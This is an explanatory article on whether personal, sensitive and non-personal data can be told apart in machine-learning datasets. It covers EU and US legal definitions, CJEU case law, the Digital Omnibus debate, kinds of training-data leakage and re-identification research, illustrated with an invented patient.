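# Whether personal and sensitive data can be separated in machine-learning datasets, and what that means for leakage

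## Three labels for data and the ways a model can leak it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Many of these examples are data about people, such as hospital records, emails, photographs and loan histories. Developers and regulators commonly label such data personal, sensitive or non-personal, and the label determines which safeguards apply. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, anyone who uses personal data needs a legal basis, and anyone who uses sensitive data must also meet one of the law's exemptions. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities, starts from this rule.

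A wrong label therefore brings the wrong safeguards, and some mistakes are more serious than others. *Putting Privacy into Perspective* (2019) explains that the lawful use of any personal data requires adequate security, and that sensitive data may require more. A developer who labels patients' data as merely personal still owes the patients some protection. If the developer labels the data as non-personal, the patients are owed none under data-protection law, though the law on business secrets may still cover the file.

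Labelling data too cautiously also has drawbacks. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that EU rules overestimate the danger of releasing a trained model and so push developers towards defences that make their models less useful. His example is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation reveals. He writes that a limit strict enough to give meaningful protection can cause two-digit drops in a model's accuracy.

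### Where the labels come from

*Survey* (Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues, 2021), a review of how trained models leak data, divides data into three kinds. Personal data relate, directly or indirectly, to an identified or identifiable living person. Sensitive data are personal data that the law protects more strongly, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation. Non-personal data are everything else. The first two labels are close even in the review's own example of personal data, which is what Britain's National Health Service collects at routine check-ups. Much of that is health data, which is also sensitive.

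The EU's AI Act uses the same division. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act takes its definitions of "personal data" and the special categories (the EU's legal term for the listed kinds of sensitive data) from earlier data-protection law. It defines non-personal data as data other than personal data, so any doubt about what counts as personal is also a doubt about what counts as non-personal.

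Outside the law, people use these terms more loosely. *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (2025) points out that some authors write "sensitive" when they mean "personal". Researchers on data anonymisation often use "sensitive" more narrowly. In their standard set-up, which *From Principle to Practice* (2023) describes, a table has many columns about a person and only one counts as sensitive. Two teams can therefore both report that they protected "the sensitive data" when they protected very different things.

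Jegorova and colleagues note in their survey that methods exist for separating personal from sensitive data. A later example is SPeDaC, a text corpus introduced in *Is Your Model Sensitive?* (2022) for training and testing programs that identify kinds of sensitive personal data. Yet researchers commonly treat all the data they receive as sensitive, even after anonymisation, because they often work with data whose subjects never consented to the research. The survey marks sensitive features with a star, so under this cautious approach every feature and every sample gets one.

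That habit is only weak evidence that sorting fails, because Jegorova and colleagues cite consent as the reason for it and give no error rates for the sorting methods. It does show how researchers behave when a mistake would affect someone who never agreed to take part.

### Two lines, drawn by different questions

The three labels depend on two separate questions, so they don't form a single scale. The first is whether anybody can identify the person behind the data, for which European law has a detailed test. The second is what the information would reveal about that person.

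Specialists in database privacy have long distinguished identity disclosure from attribute disclosure. In Domingo-Ferrer's summary, identity disclosure means linking an unnamed piece of data to the person it describes, and attribute disclosure means learning a confidential value, such as an income or a diagnosis, for a particular person. Either can happen without the other. Someone may work out whose record they are looking at and find nothing confidential in it. Or they may narrow a neighbour's record down to four possible rows in a medical table and notice that all four have the same diagnosis. They then know the neighbour's diagnosis without knowing which row is the neighbour's.

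Under the law, sensitive data are a subset of personal data, so a table of diagnoses with no identifiable patients counts as non-personal, however intimate its contents. If someone later finds a way to identify the patients, the table goes directly from the weakest label, non-personal, to the strongest, sensitive. This makes the researchers' caution with anonymised medical data easier to understand.

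### Dataset, record, model

The AI Act defines training data as the data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". These parameters are numbers, often millions or billions of them. A training program gives the model an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this across the dataset. The trained model consists of the final numbers and the procedure for applying them to new input. It holds no list of the examples, but some of them leave traces in the numbers that an outsider can find.

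A record is all the data known to concern one person. The EDPB uses the word in this broad sense and includes images. So a record may span several rows of a table, and all the photographs of one woman in a face dataset may form a single record. An attribute is one value within a record, such as the person's age.

In *SoK*, a review of ways to use less data in machine learning, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) describe a hospital that gathers patient data from paper forms, online surveys and medical devices. The hospital pays a cloud company to train and run a model that predicts who will develop a certain disease. The review lists six places where an adversary could get at the data, including the collection step, the stored files and the finished model. Leakage, in the sense that matters for trained models, happens only at the finished model. Copying the hospital's database without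 permission is a breach, which need not involve a model.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, draw a similar boundary for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They separate the leakage of training data from four other kinds of incident, such as a provider exposing users' chats or a user asking a model to guess a stranger's location from a photograph. Labels on training data do little to prevent these other harms, which Mireshghallah and Li consider more pressing than memorisation.

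Nora Hale is an invented patient of such a hospital. Her record has three parts. The first is a table row with her age (47), postcode and diagnosis (a rare lung disease); the hospital has deleted her name. The second is a free-text note in which a clinician wrote that she gets breathless on the stairs of the church tower where she rings the bells, and that her sister has the same disease. The third is a chest X-ray that shows a metal plate from an old collarbone fracture and has a few handwritten characters in the corner. In this example, the hospital trains a disease predictor on the rows, a language model on the notes and an image generator on the X-rays.

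### The kinds of leak

Memorisation is the retention of specific training examples, closely enough for the model to reproduce or recognise them. Jegorova and colleagues describe its signature as the model assigning a sample a likelihood far above what chance would explain. The plainest result is verbatim output, where a user types the opening words of Nora's note and the language model reproduces the rest. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that language models have completed such openings with email addresses, phone numbers and locations. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) treats memorised text as a privacy risk only when it is both clinically revealing and specific to the patient, which excludes the template phrases that fill clinical notes, such as "no known allergies".

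Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. An acquaintance who knows the values in Nora's row could test whether the disease predictor was trained on it. Training reduces a model's errors on the examples it has seen. In one simple attack that NIST describes, the attacker therefore runs the model on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the error falls below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples.

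Learning that someone's record was in a dataset can reveal sensitive information about them. The EDPB gives the example of a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club, from which an observer can infer that Alex was in the original data and so belongs to the club. Similarly, if every patient in a training set had Nora's illness, learning that she was among them would reveal her diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer notes that this holds even when the table has no column for disease. He also objects that unless the dataset covers a whole population, the matching record might belong to someone else with the same values, so the person can plausibly deny being in it. Nora would have a harder time denying it than most people because she has a rare disease and a known postcode.

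In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and works out the rest. A neighbour who knows Nora's age and postcode could combine them with different diagnoses, run a membership test on each combination, and keep the diagnosis from the combination that appears to have been in the predictor's training data.

Property inference reveals facts about the dataset as a whole. An insurer studying the predictor might learn that a third of the hospital's training patients had lung disease, a figure the hospital never meant to publish. Domingo-Ferrer sees little danger to individuals in this, except when a model is trained on one person's data, such as health readings from a single phone, because facts about that dataset are also facts about the person. Jegorova and colleagues define property inference differently, as extracting a particular sensitive feature from a model. NIST and *Securing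 AI Systems* (2025) use the term only for facts about the whole dataset, which is more useful for working out whose privacy is at risk.

Reconstruction means recovering training records, in whole or in part. Someone with access to the image generator might obtain a near copy of Nora's X-ray, including the plate. NIST cautions that model inversion, a weaker technique, yields only a typical member of a class, so its output would look like the chest of a patient with Nora's disease but not necessarily like her own.

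Membership inference may make a worse leak possible, so a developer takes a risk by dismissing it as the mildest. Domingo-Ferrer points out that an attacker with a reliable membership test could rebuild a table by trying every possible row. With 100 ages, 1,000 postcodes and 500 diagnoses, that takes 50 million tests, which a computer can manage. The same method won't work on a paragraph of text or an X-ray, because he puts the limit of feasible search at about 64 bits of information and both contain far more. An attacker who wants Nora's note therefore has to rely on the model having memorised it. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) extends the connection to the recovery of actual training examples.

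### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

Jegorova and colleagues classify leakage by who causes it. A passive user works with the model as its designers intended, and any training data the model shows them are involuntary leakage. An adversary tries to extract data, sometimes through queries alone (black-box access) and sometimes with access to the model's internal numbers (white-box access). Memorisation and overfitting, where a model performs much better on its training examples than on new ones, contribute to both kinds of leakage. Avoiding overfitting helps but is not enough, since models that generalise well can also memorise.

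Leakage through ordinary use is easy to observe in chatbots. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that up to 15% of the text popular models produced for everyday tasks, such as writing a letter, overlapped with snippets from the internet. Much of that overlap may be stock phrasing that isn't about any specific person.

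Deliberate attacks usually extract more training text than natural requests do. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that far more came out under prefix attacks, in which the attacker supplies the start of a passage for the model to continue. But the same models produced about as much training text when given no prompt, or a single common word, as they did under attack. An empty prompt takes no skill or knowledge of the data, so a hospital cannot assume that only a determined expert would see Nora's note.

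### Labels for Nora's record

The table row contains no name. Many people are 47 and many live in Nora's postcode, but perhaps nobody else there has her disease. Whether the row concerns an identifiable person may depend on who is looking. The hospital has its full files, the neighbour has heard about the illness, and the cloud company receives only the table. If Nora is identifiable, the row is sensitive because it contains a diagnosis; otherwise it is non-personal.

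The clinician's note is clearly health data, but its asides are harder to classify. Ringing church bells might be a hobby, a sign of religious belief, or a detail that identifies the patient to others in the parish. The remark about the sister is health information about a second person, who may never have visited the hospital. The EDPB accepts that one piece of information can belong to more than one record, but that does not settle whose data a sorter should consider the remark to be.

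Nora's X-ray doesn't show her face or name, but it does show handwriting and a metal plate. Jegorova and colleagues warn that a generative model trained on X-rays with handwritten notes or recognisable implants might occasionally reproduce a look-alike of an identifiable image. A technician could crop out the handwriting and mask the plate. Would the image then be non-personal, or would the ribs and lungs still identify her?

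## Personal data and the test of identifiability

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, not a company. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB splits the definition into two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether someone can identify that person. If the answer to either is no, the data are anonymous. Nora Hale's table row plainly relates to her, so whether it is personal data depends on whether anyone can identify her. With other training data, it is harder to say whether the information relates to a person.

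### When information relates to a person

Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect, and any one of these is enough. Content is the simple case, since an employee's file or a photograph describes the person directly.

Information about something other than a person can relate to that person by purpose, if an organisation uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate or influence them. In the EDPB's example, a house's value describes a building, but it relates to the owner once a tax office uses it to work out the owner's taxes. A car's service record likewise relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity.

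Information relates to a person through its effect if using it could change how that person is treated, even if nobody collected it for that reason. A taxi firm might record its cars' locations to plan better routes. Those locations also reveal how each driver performs and when each driver takes a break, so the data relate to the drivers too. The EDPB asks for a "concrete possibility" of different treatment, which rules out far-fetched effects.

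Purpose and effect are hard to judge when sorting a dataset because neither is visible in the file. A column of house prices looks the same whether an economist uses it to train a price forecaster or a tax office uses it to set bills. Training data often pass from one project to another, so a label that was right for one use may be wrong for the next. The EDPB also warns that even totals and averages may relate to an individual if a technique exists for extracting facts about that individual from them.

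### When a person is identifiable

The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. On a street where several people wear black suits and several are walking dogs, "the person in a black suit walking a dog" may fit only one person.

The same principle applies to online advertising. In another EDPB example, several websites send an advertising company a record of the pages each visitor opened, along with a pseudonym derived from the visitor's device settings. The company never learns the visitor's name, but it can recognise the visitor on the next site and choose which adverts to show, so the EDPB considers the visitor identifiable.

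Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, only the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone count, whether the organisation holding the data or another person would use them. (Recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but do not bind as its articles do.) That likelihood depends on factors such as cost, time and available technology. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has said that a means doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much effort that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

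The EDPB's draft cautions organisations against relying on a supposed lack of motive to dismiss the risk of re-identification, because motives change and people also identify others by accident. Under the draft, a contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical safeguards.

Even a real legal prohibition may not be enough to make data anonymous for everyone. The draft describes a media company that wants to share data with a public authority but keeps the information needed to identify people on poorly secured servers. The authority obeys the law, so the data are anonymous for it. But criminals who intercepted the data could also break into the servers, so for them the same data would be personal.

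### The court cases before 2025

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the German state because its websites logged visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that devices use on the internet. Visitors often received a new number each time they connected, and only the internet provider knew who had which number. In *Breyer* (2016), the CJEU nevertheless ruled that such an address could be personal data for the website's operator, because the operator had a realistic way to obtain the identifying information. After a cyberattack, German law allowed it to seek the provider's records through the authorities.

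Ulrich Baumgartner, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sees *Breyer* as the start of a "relative" approach, in which the court examines whether a particular holder of the data can identify the person. Under the rival "absolute" approach, data are personal for everyone if anyone can identify the person. Baumgartner complains that data-protection authorities kept to the absolute approach for years despite the court's rulings.

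*Nowak* (2017) was mainly about the words "relating to". Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted to see the script of an exam he had failed, and the Irish data-protection authority told him that exam scripts were not personal data. The CJEU held that they were, because a candidate's answers reflect his knowledge and thinking, and the examiner's comments are opinions about him that can affect his career. It did not matter that the examiner might not know whose script it was, since the exam body could find out.

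The court added that the comments also related to the examiner who wrote them. By the same reasoning, the remark in Nora's note about her sister relates to both women and perhaps to the clinician, so someone sorting the data cannot assume that each remark relates to only one person.

In *Scania* (2023), a German association of vehicle-parts dealers sought data from the truck maker Scania, including vehicle identification numbers. The CJEU ruled that such a number, which identifies a truck, becomes personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person, for example through a registration certificate that names the owner. If the dealers had such means, the numbers were personal data for them, and indirectly for Scania, even if Scania itself could not identify anybody.

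*IAB Europe* (2024) concerned a string of characters that records which advertising uses a web visitor has accepted. IAB Europe, the trade body behind the system, did not hold visitors' IP addresses, but its members did and had to give it identifying information on request. The CJEU held that the string could be personal data for IAB Europe too.

These rulings do not go nearly as far as the absolute approach. In each one, the court looked for an actual connection between the holder and the identifying information, such as a legal procedure, a trading relationship or a membership rule. But a developer still can't safely assume that its data isn't personal just because it doesn't have the names, since its partners might have them.

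### One set of comments, two holders

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017 it took action over Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and later asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) reports that the SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. The SRB kept the proofs of identity separate from the comments and gave each comment a random 33-digit code.

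In June 2019 the SRB sent 1,104 comments to Deloitte, the consultancy that had valued the bank. Deloitte received codes in place of names, and only the SRB could link the two. Data like these, where someone still holds the key, are pseudonymised.

Several participants complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. It argued that pseudonymised data are always personal because the identifying information exists somewhere. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, ruling that it should have checked whether Deloitte could identify the participants.

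The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (4 September 2025) overturned that ruling but rejected the EDPS's general argument. The court held that the comments clearly related to their authors, because an opinion expresses a person's thinking. The comments were personal data for the SRB because it held the key. Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation can prevent anyone without the key from identifying the authors, and the same comments are anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify them. The court did not decide whether Deloitte could identify the authors, because the complaint did not depend on it.

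The complaint depended on the SRB's duty to tell people which recipients would get their data. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and it is part of the organisation's relationship with the people who supply the data. The comments were personal data in the SRB's hands when it collected them, so it had to name Deloitte regardless of what Deloitte could later do with them. The case then went back to the General Court for the SRB's remaining argument, about its right to good administration.

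The SRB case concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the CJEU interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's. A hospital that plans to share coded records with an AI company should therefore tell patients, even if the company will never be able to identify them.

According to Chiara, the judgment lets a recipient treat pseudonymised data as non-personal if the sender's safeguards hide people's identities, the recipient can neither undo those safeguards nor identify the people another way, and the recipient does not pass the data to someone who can. Chiara adds that the court set no standard for the safeguards, so each dispute will depend on its facts.

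The condition about other routes is hard to meet with free text. A 33-digit code hides a shareholder's name, but a comment that begins by describing the author's 30 years as manager of a particular branch could still identify them. Similarly, Nora's note would still mention the bell-ringing, whatever code was used.

### A label for data and holder together

After the SRB judgment, calling a dataset personal or anonymous makes little sense without saying who holds it. The EDPB supported the EDPS in court, but in its draft guidelines of July 2026 it accepts that information may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another.

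Nora's row is personal data for the hospital because the hospital can identify her. The cloud company that trains the disease predictor may not be able to identify her, but it works on the hospital's instructions. In such cases, the EDPB judges the data from the perspective of the organisation that gives the instructions. The row is therefore personal data for the cloud company too, which prevents the hospital from escaping its duties by hiring a contractor.

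The result may differ for an independent research institute that receives the same row and decides for itself how to use it. The EDPB would judge the data from the institute's perspective, and the row is anonymous for the institute if it has no realistic way of finding Nora. Two organisations with identical copies of a training set can therefore have different legal duties.

The institute's label may become wrong even if no value in Nora's row changes. If the institute is likely to pass the rows to a partner that keeps a register of people with rare lung diseases, the EDPB would treat them as personal data for the partner and indirectly for the institute. Even without a transfer, the rows could become personal data for the institute if it bought such a register and joined it to the table.

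Publishing data makes identification more likely because many more people can read it. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the CJEU considered whether an EU press release contained personal data. The release was intended for journalists, so the court took into account what investigative journalists could find out, which is more than an average reader could. Anyone who posts a medical dataset online for other developers has to consider what similarly capable readers could find out, and what Nora's neighbours could.

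Anonymous data can also become personal as identification techniques improve and more information about people becomes available. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data from time to time. This is particularly difficult for machine learning because a model may stay in use for years after training, and rows that were anonymous at training may have since become personal. If a dataset's documentation labels data as anonymous or personal, it should at least state which holder the label applies to and when it was assigned.

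### The attempt to rewrite the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to write the relative approach into the GDPR itself. Its bill, the Digital Omnibus, would amend several digital laws at once. It would keep the present wording of Article 4(1) and add three sentences, which Baumgartner quotes in full:

- Information about a person is not necessarily personal data for everyone merely because someone else can identify that person.
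- Information is not personal for an entity that cannot identify the person by the means it is reasonably likely to use.
- Information does not become personal for an entity merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

The bill would also have let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

Supporters' main argument was legal certainty. B9+ (2026), a group of business federations from 11 EU countries, complained in a March statement that national authorities interpret the present definition differently and that this discourages responsible uses of data, including AI training. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), by the privacy think tank CIPL, adds that court rulings alone will not settle the threshold, and that too broad a definition diverts limited compliance budgets from the risks that matter to people.

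Baumgartner argues that the new sentence on later recipients would remove a dilemma created by another EU law, the Data Act, which obliges companies to share certain data with users and third parties. A company that holds only technical data cannot easily tell whether each applicant could link the data to a person, so it may breach the GDPR if it shares them and the Data Act if it refuses.

In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a February summary of their joint opinion, the regulators EDPB and EDPS urged legislators to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the CJEU's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also opposed letting the Commission decide what stops being personal data after pseudonymisation. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators were also concerned in the opinion that organisations would look for loopholes.

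The regulators are at least partly right about the case law. Baumgartner, who supports the change, acknowledges that the sentence on later recipients would overrule part of *Scania* and of the SRB judgment. The practical difference could be large. A data broker might delete the names from a file and sell it to an AI company that can restore them. Under the current rulings, the broker is responsible for handing over personal data, although Baumgartner thinks the GDPR should apply only to the transfer itself. Under the proposed sentence, the buyer's ability to restore the names would not by itself make the file personal data for the broker.

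The bill also relied more on legal prohibitions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working document, reproduces a recital in which the Commission cited the EU's ban on users of shared health data re-identifying people. On that reasoning, a researcher who received Nora's row under the ban might treat it as non-personal. The EDPB's draft also assumes that people generally obey the law, except where there is evidence that they don't.

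noyb's *Ranking* (2026), from the campaign group led by the privacy activist Max Schrems, makes the broadest criticism, that the original proposal would have taken even online advertising outside the GDPR. This is uncertain. The three sentences do not redefine "identify", so an advertiser that recognises a visitor without knowing the name would still identify that visitor on the EDPB's reading. An advertiser could dispute that reading, though, and the new wording would have given it more to argue with. Marina Kaljurand, a leading negotiator on the bill in the European Parliament, expected the change to create more legal uncertainty, as Newman (2026), in *EU’s draft digital rules on personal data create uncertainty, lawmaker says*, reported.

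The member states' governments sided with the regulators. By April 2026, a majority of national delegations wanted to delete the new definition, according to a note from the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that the text that followed in May moved a version of the relative test into a recital and replaced the Commission's power to set criteria with a request for an EDPB opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation. Barczentewicz supports the Commission's version and thinks losing that power matters more than losing the new definition. He thinks the body that enforces a law should not also decide its scope.

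In October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position. It keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council, the Parliament and the Commission cannot begin final talks until the Parliament agrees its own position.

The Parliament does not have a position yet. Two of its committees share the bill, and they presented a draft report on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). Members then proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online-tracking rules. By noyb's own scoring, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, did the most to weaken privacy, partly by trying to limit the scope of the law, while the Socialists, Greens and Left did more to protect it. *Digital Omnibus*, a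 news item of 7 December 2026 from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that divisions inside the EPP have paused the Parliament's negotiations.

For now, the existing wording of Article 4(1) applies, together with the SRB judgment. The Council's decision to keep that wording leaves the relative approach in place, because the CJEU based that approach on the existing text. The Parliament could still reintroduce the narrower definition.

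### American definitions

American lawyers and engineers more often speak of "personally identifiable information", or PII. The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and the meaning of PII varies by statute. Many state data-breach laws define the data they cover by a list of fields, typically a person's name in combination with a social security number, a driving-licence number or the details needed to access a bank account.

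A list is easy to apply because a program can search a table for social security numbers much more reliably than it can judge what a stranger might find out. But a list misses any identifying detail that was left off it. Nora's row has no name, so it would fall outside a typical breach law of this kind even if half her parish could recognise her from it. Some American definitions are broader, including the one in a 2010 NIST guide, which also covers information that someone could link to an individual. A developer who reports having "removed the PII" may have met either of these very different standards.

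California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closer to the European definition. It covers information that someone could reasonably link, directly or indirectly, with a particular consumer or household. Its examples include browsing history and the inferences a company draws to profile someone. Since 2025 the Act has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which brings some trained models within the definition.

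Unlike the GDPR, however, the Act excludes publicly available information. The exclusion covers government records and information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public. If Nora wrote about her illness on an open website under her own name, the post would be personal data in Europe, but a Californian company collecting web pages to train a language model might be able to treat it as outside the Act. The model could memorise the post just as easily in either place, so in this case the legal label is a poor guide to what might leak.

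In *The PII Problem* (2011), the American law professors Paul Schwartz and Daniel Solove criticised American statutes for often defining personal information too narrowly, and European law for treating information about identified and identifiable people alike. They proposed instead to place information on a scale by its risk of identification, with three categories. Information is "identified" when it singles out a specific person, "identifiable" when someone could possibly link it to a specific person but probably won't, and "non-identifiable" when the risk is only remote.

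Schwartz and Solove would give identified information the full set of protections, including people's rights to see and correct what an organisation holds about them. For identifiable information, they would keep duties such as security but drop the rights of access and correction. A company that had to show Nora her row would first have to work out which row was hers, creating the link that the missing name had prevented. Lighter duties would also give companies a reason to store data in a less identifiable form.

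The GDPR has since adopted part of this reasoning. Under Article 11, an organisation need not collect extra information to identify someone solely to comply with the regulation. But the GDPR still has a single threshold between personal and anonymous data, while the scale would need two. Applying each threshold would require an estimate of how likely identification is, which would still depend on who holds the data and what else they can obtain. The scale would make some mistakes less harmful, since a dataset wrongly classed as identifiable would at least keep its security protections, but one wrongly classed as non-identifiable would have no more protection than it has now.

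## Non-personal data and the risk of re-identification

Deleting the names from a table removes its direct identifiers, the values that are each enough to identify one person. It usually leaves quasi-identifiers, which identify someone only when combined. Postcode, birth date and sex are the standard example. Thousands of people may share any one of these values, but very few share all three.

In a postcode area with 10,000 residents whose ages run evenly from 0 to 77, there are 365 × 78 × 2 = 56,940 possible combinations of birth date and sex. Any other resident has a 1 in 56,940 chance of sharing a given person's combination, so the chance that none of the other 9,999 shares it is (1 − 1/56,940)^9,999, or about 84%. About 84% of residents therefore have a unique combination, and anyone who knows their birth date, sex and postcode can pick out their row.

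This is close to the best-known estimate for real people, by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who calculated in 2000 that zip code, birth date and sex single out 87% of the US population. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got about 63%. The result depends heavily on how many people live in the area. With 30,000 residents, the sum above gives 59%. People of similar ages also cluster, in student districts for example, which lowers the figure further.

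Recording age in years instead of a full birth date makes people harder to re-identify, unless the location is very precise. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), 44% of Americans are the only person of their sex and age in their census block, a small area that may hold only a few households. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the share is over 95%.

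Nora Hale's row gives her postcode and her age in years, 47. If 10,000 people live in that postcode, about 128 of them are 47, so her age and postcode alone are fairly unlikely to identify her. But if her disease affects one person in 10,000, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the other 127 has it. A neighbour who has heard about her illness could therefore use the diagnosis as a quasi-identifier to find her row.

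### Hiding each person in a group

Sweeney also helped develop a common defence, k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k rows. To meet this condition, a publisher replaces exact values with coarser ones, such as ages with age bands, and deletes any rows whose combinations are still too rare. Some quasi-identifiers do more than others to single people out. *What makes you unique?* (2021) analysed about 7.5 million voter records from North Carolina and found that zip code and age contributed most to making voters unique.

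Suppose Nora's hospital publishes these six rows, with age and postcode as the quasi-identifiers:

| Age | Postcode starts with | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 41 | Asthma |
| 40–49 | 41 | Nora's lung disease |
| 40–49 | 41 | Diabetes |
| 60–69 | 41 | Lung cancer |
| 60–69 | 41 | Lung cancer |
| 60–69 | 41 | Lung cancer |

The table is 3-anonymous. Someone who knows Nora's age and postcode can narrow the search to three rows but no further.

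The patients in their sixties have much less protection because they all have lung cancer. Anyone who knows that a 64-year-old friend is in the table learns the friend's diagnosis, so grouping rows does not prevent attribute disclosure.

Nora's group has three different diagnoses, but another dataset can still reveal hers. Suppose a second hospital also treated her and published its own 3-anonymous table, in which the group that fits her contains lung disease, migraine and arthritis. Only lung disease appears in both groups, so anyone who knows that she attended both hospitals can infer that she has it. Neither hospital could have found the problem by checking only its own table.

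### Attacks on tables

k-anonymity also relies on the publisher knowing which columns are quasi-identifiers. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, with numbers in place of names, so that contestants could train better recommendation programs. Few people would have thought of a film rating as identifying. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, were enough to single out 99% of the records if the attacker knew the dates to within two weeks. Their program scored each record by how well it fitted what the attacker knew and gave extra weight to obscure films. It accepted the best match only if that match scored clearly above the runner-up.

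Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the Netflix records with public ratings on the film site IMDb. In a sample of about 50 IMDb users, they found two strong matches. The other users may not have been in the Netflix data. Although nearly every record was unique, identifying the person behind one still required another source that named them.

A publisher who releases only a sample of a population can argue that any match between a record and a person may be wrong, because someone else in the population could have the same values. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, tested this argument by building a statistical model that estimates, from an incomplete dataset, how likely a match is to be correct. Across 210 populations, the model's scores for predicting who was unique ranged from 0.84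 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They calculated that an attacker could correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset using 15 demographic attributes, though the attacker would need to know all 15 values for the target.

### The reply from health researchers

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) collected the known attacks in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* to examine the claim that de-identification is easy to reverse. According to the summary in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, they found only six attacks on health data. Researchers carried out most of these as demonstrations, and most of the re-identified data had not been de-identified to existing standards, such as those under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Only one of the six attacks was on data that met such a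 standard, and it re-identified 0.013% of the records, or 13 in 100,000.

The reviewers have a commercial interest in de-identification. In a *Correction* (2015), they disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics, and repeated that all four did consulting work on de-identification. That is a reason to check the count, but doesn't make it wrong. A more serious weakness is that a single attack is little evidence of how well the standards work in general.

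Defenders of de-identification also argue that a unique record does not necessarily identify a person. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, calls a value distinguishable if it separates one person from the rest, and available if someone relevant can connect it to identifying information. A unique row may therefore be impossible to link to a person if nobody has a named list containing the same values.

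An apparent match can also be false. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) examined billing records for a 10% sample of Australian patients. One record seemed to fit a senator whose tuberculosis diagnosis was public knowledge, but it belonged to someone else. The senator's state usually recorded no more than one tuberculosis test per age group each month, but national statistics showed four for the relevant dates and age group.

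Simulating an attack therefore gives a better measure of risk than counting unique rows. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes a program that picked a patient at random and gave a simulated attacker some background facts, without revealing whether the patient was in the dataset. The program repeated this 10,000 times and calculated the average rate of correct matches.

### Linking unnamed text to people

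Skilled investigators could sometimes work out who had written an unsigned post, but it could take hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and deleted the links, names and other direct identifiers. A language-model agent with web search then tried to identify each person from a summary of what was left. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

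For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues built a four-step program:

1. A language model condenses each account's posts into a short profile.
2. Software turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and retrieves the 100 candidates closest to the target.
3. A language model picks the best candidate, or none.
4. The program makes a guess only if the model's confidence is above a set level.

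They used the program to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When the confidence threshold was set so that 99% of its guesses were right, the program identified 45.1% of the people. An adaptation of the Netflix method identified 0.1%.

The program did much worse with less information. It found 2.8% of Reddit users at the same accuracy when it had only their comments on films. When the researchers accepted 90% accuracy, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

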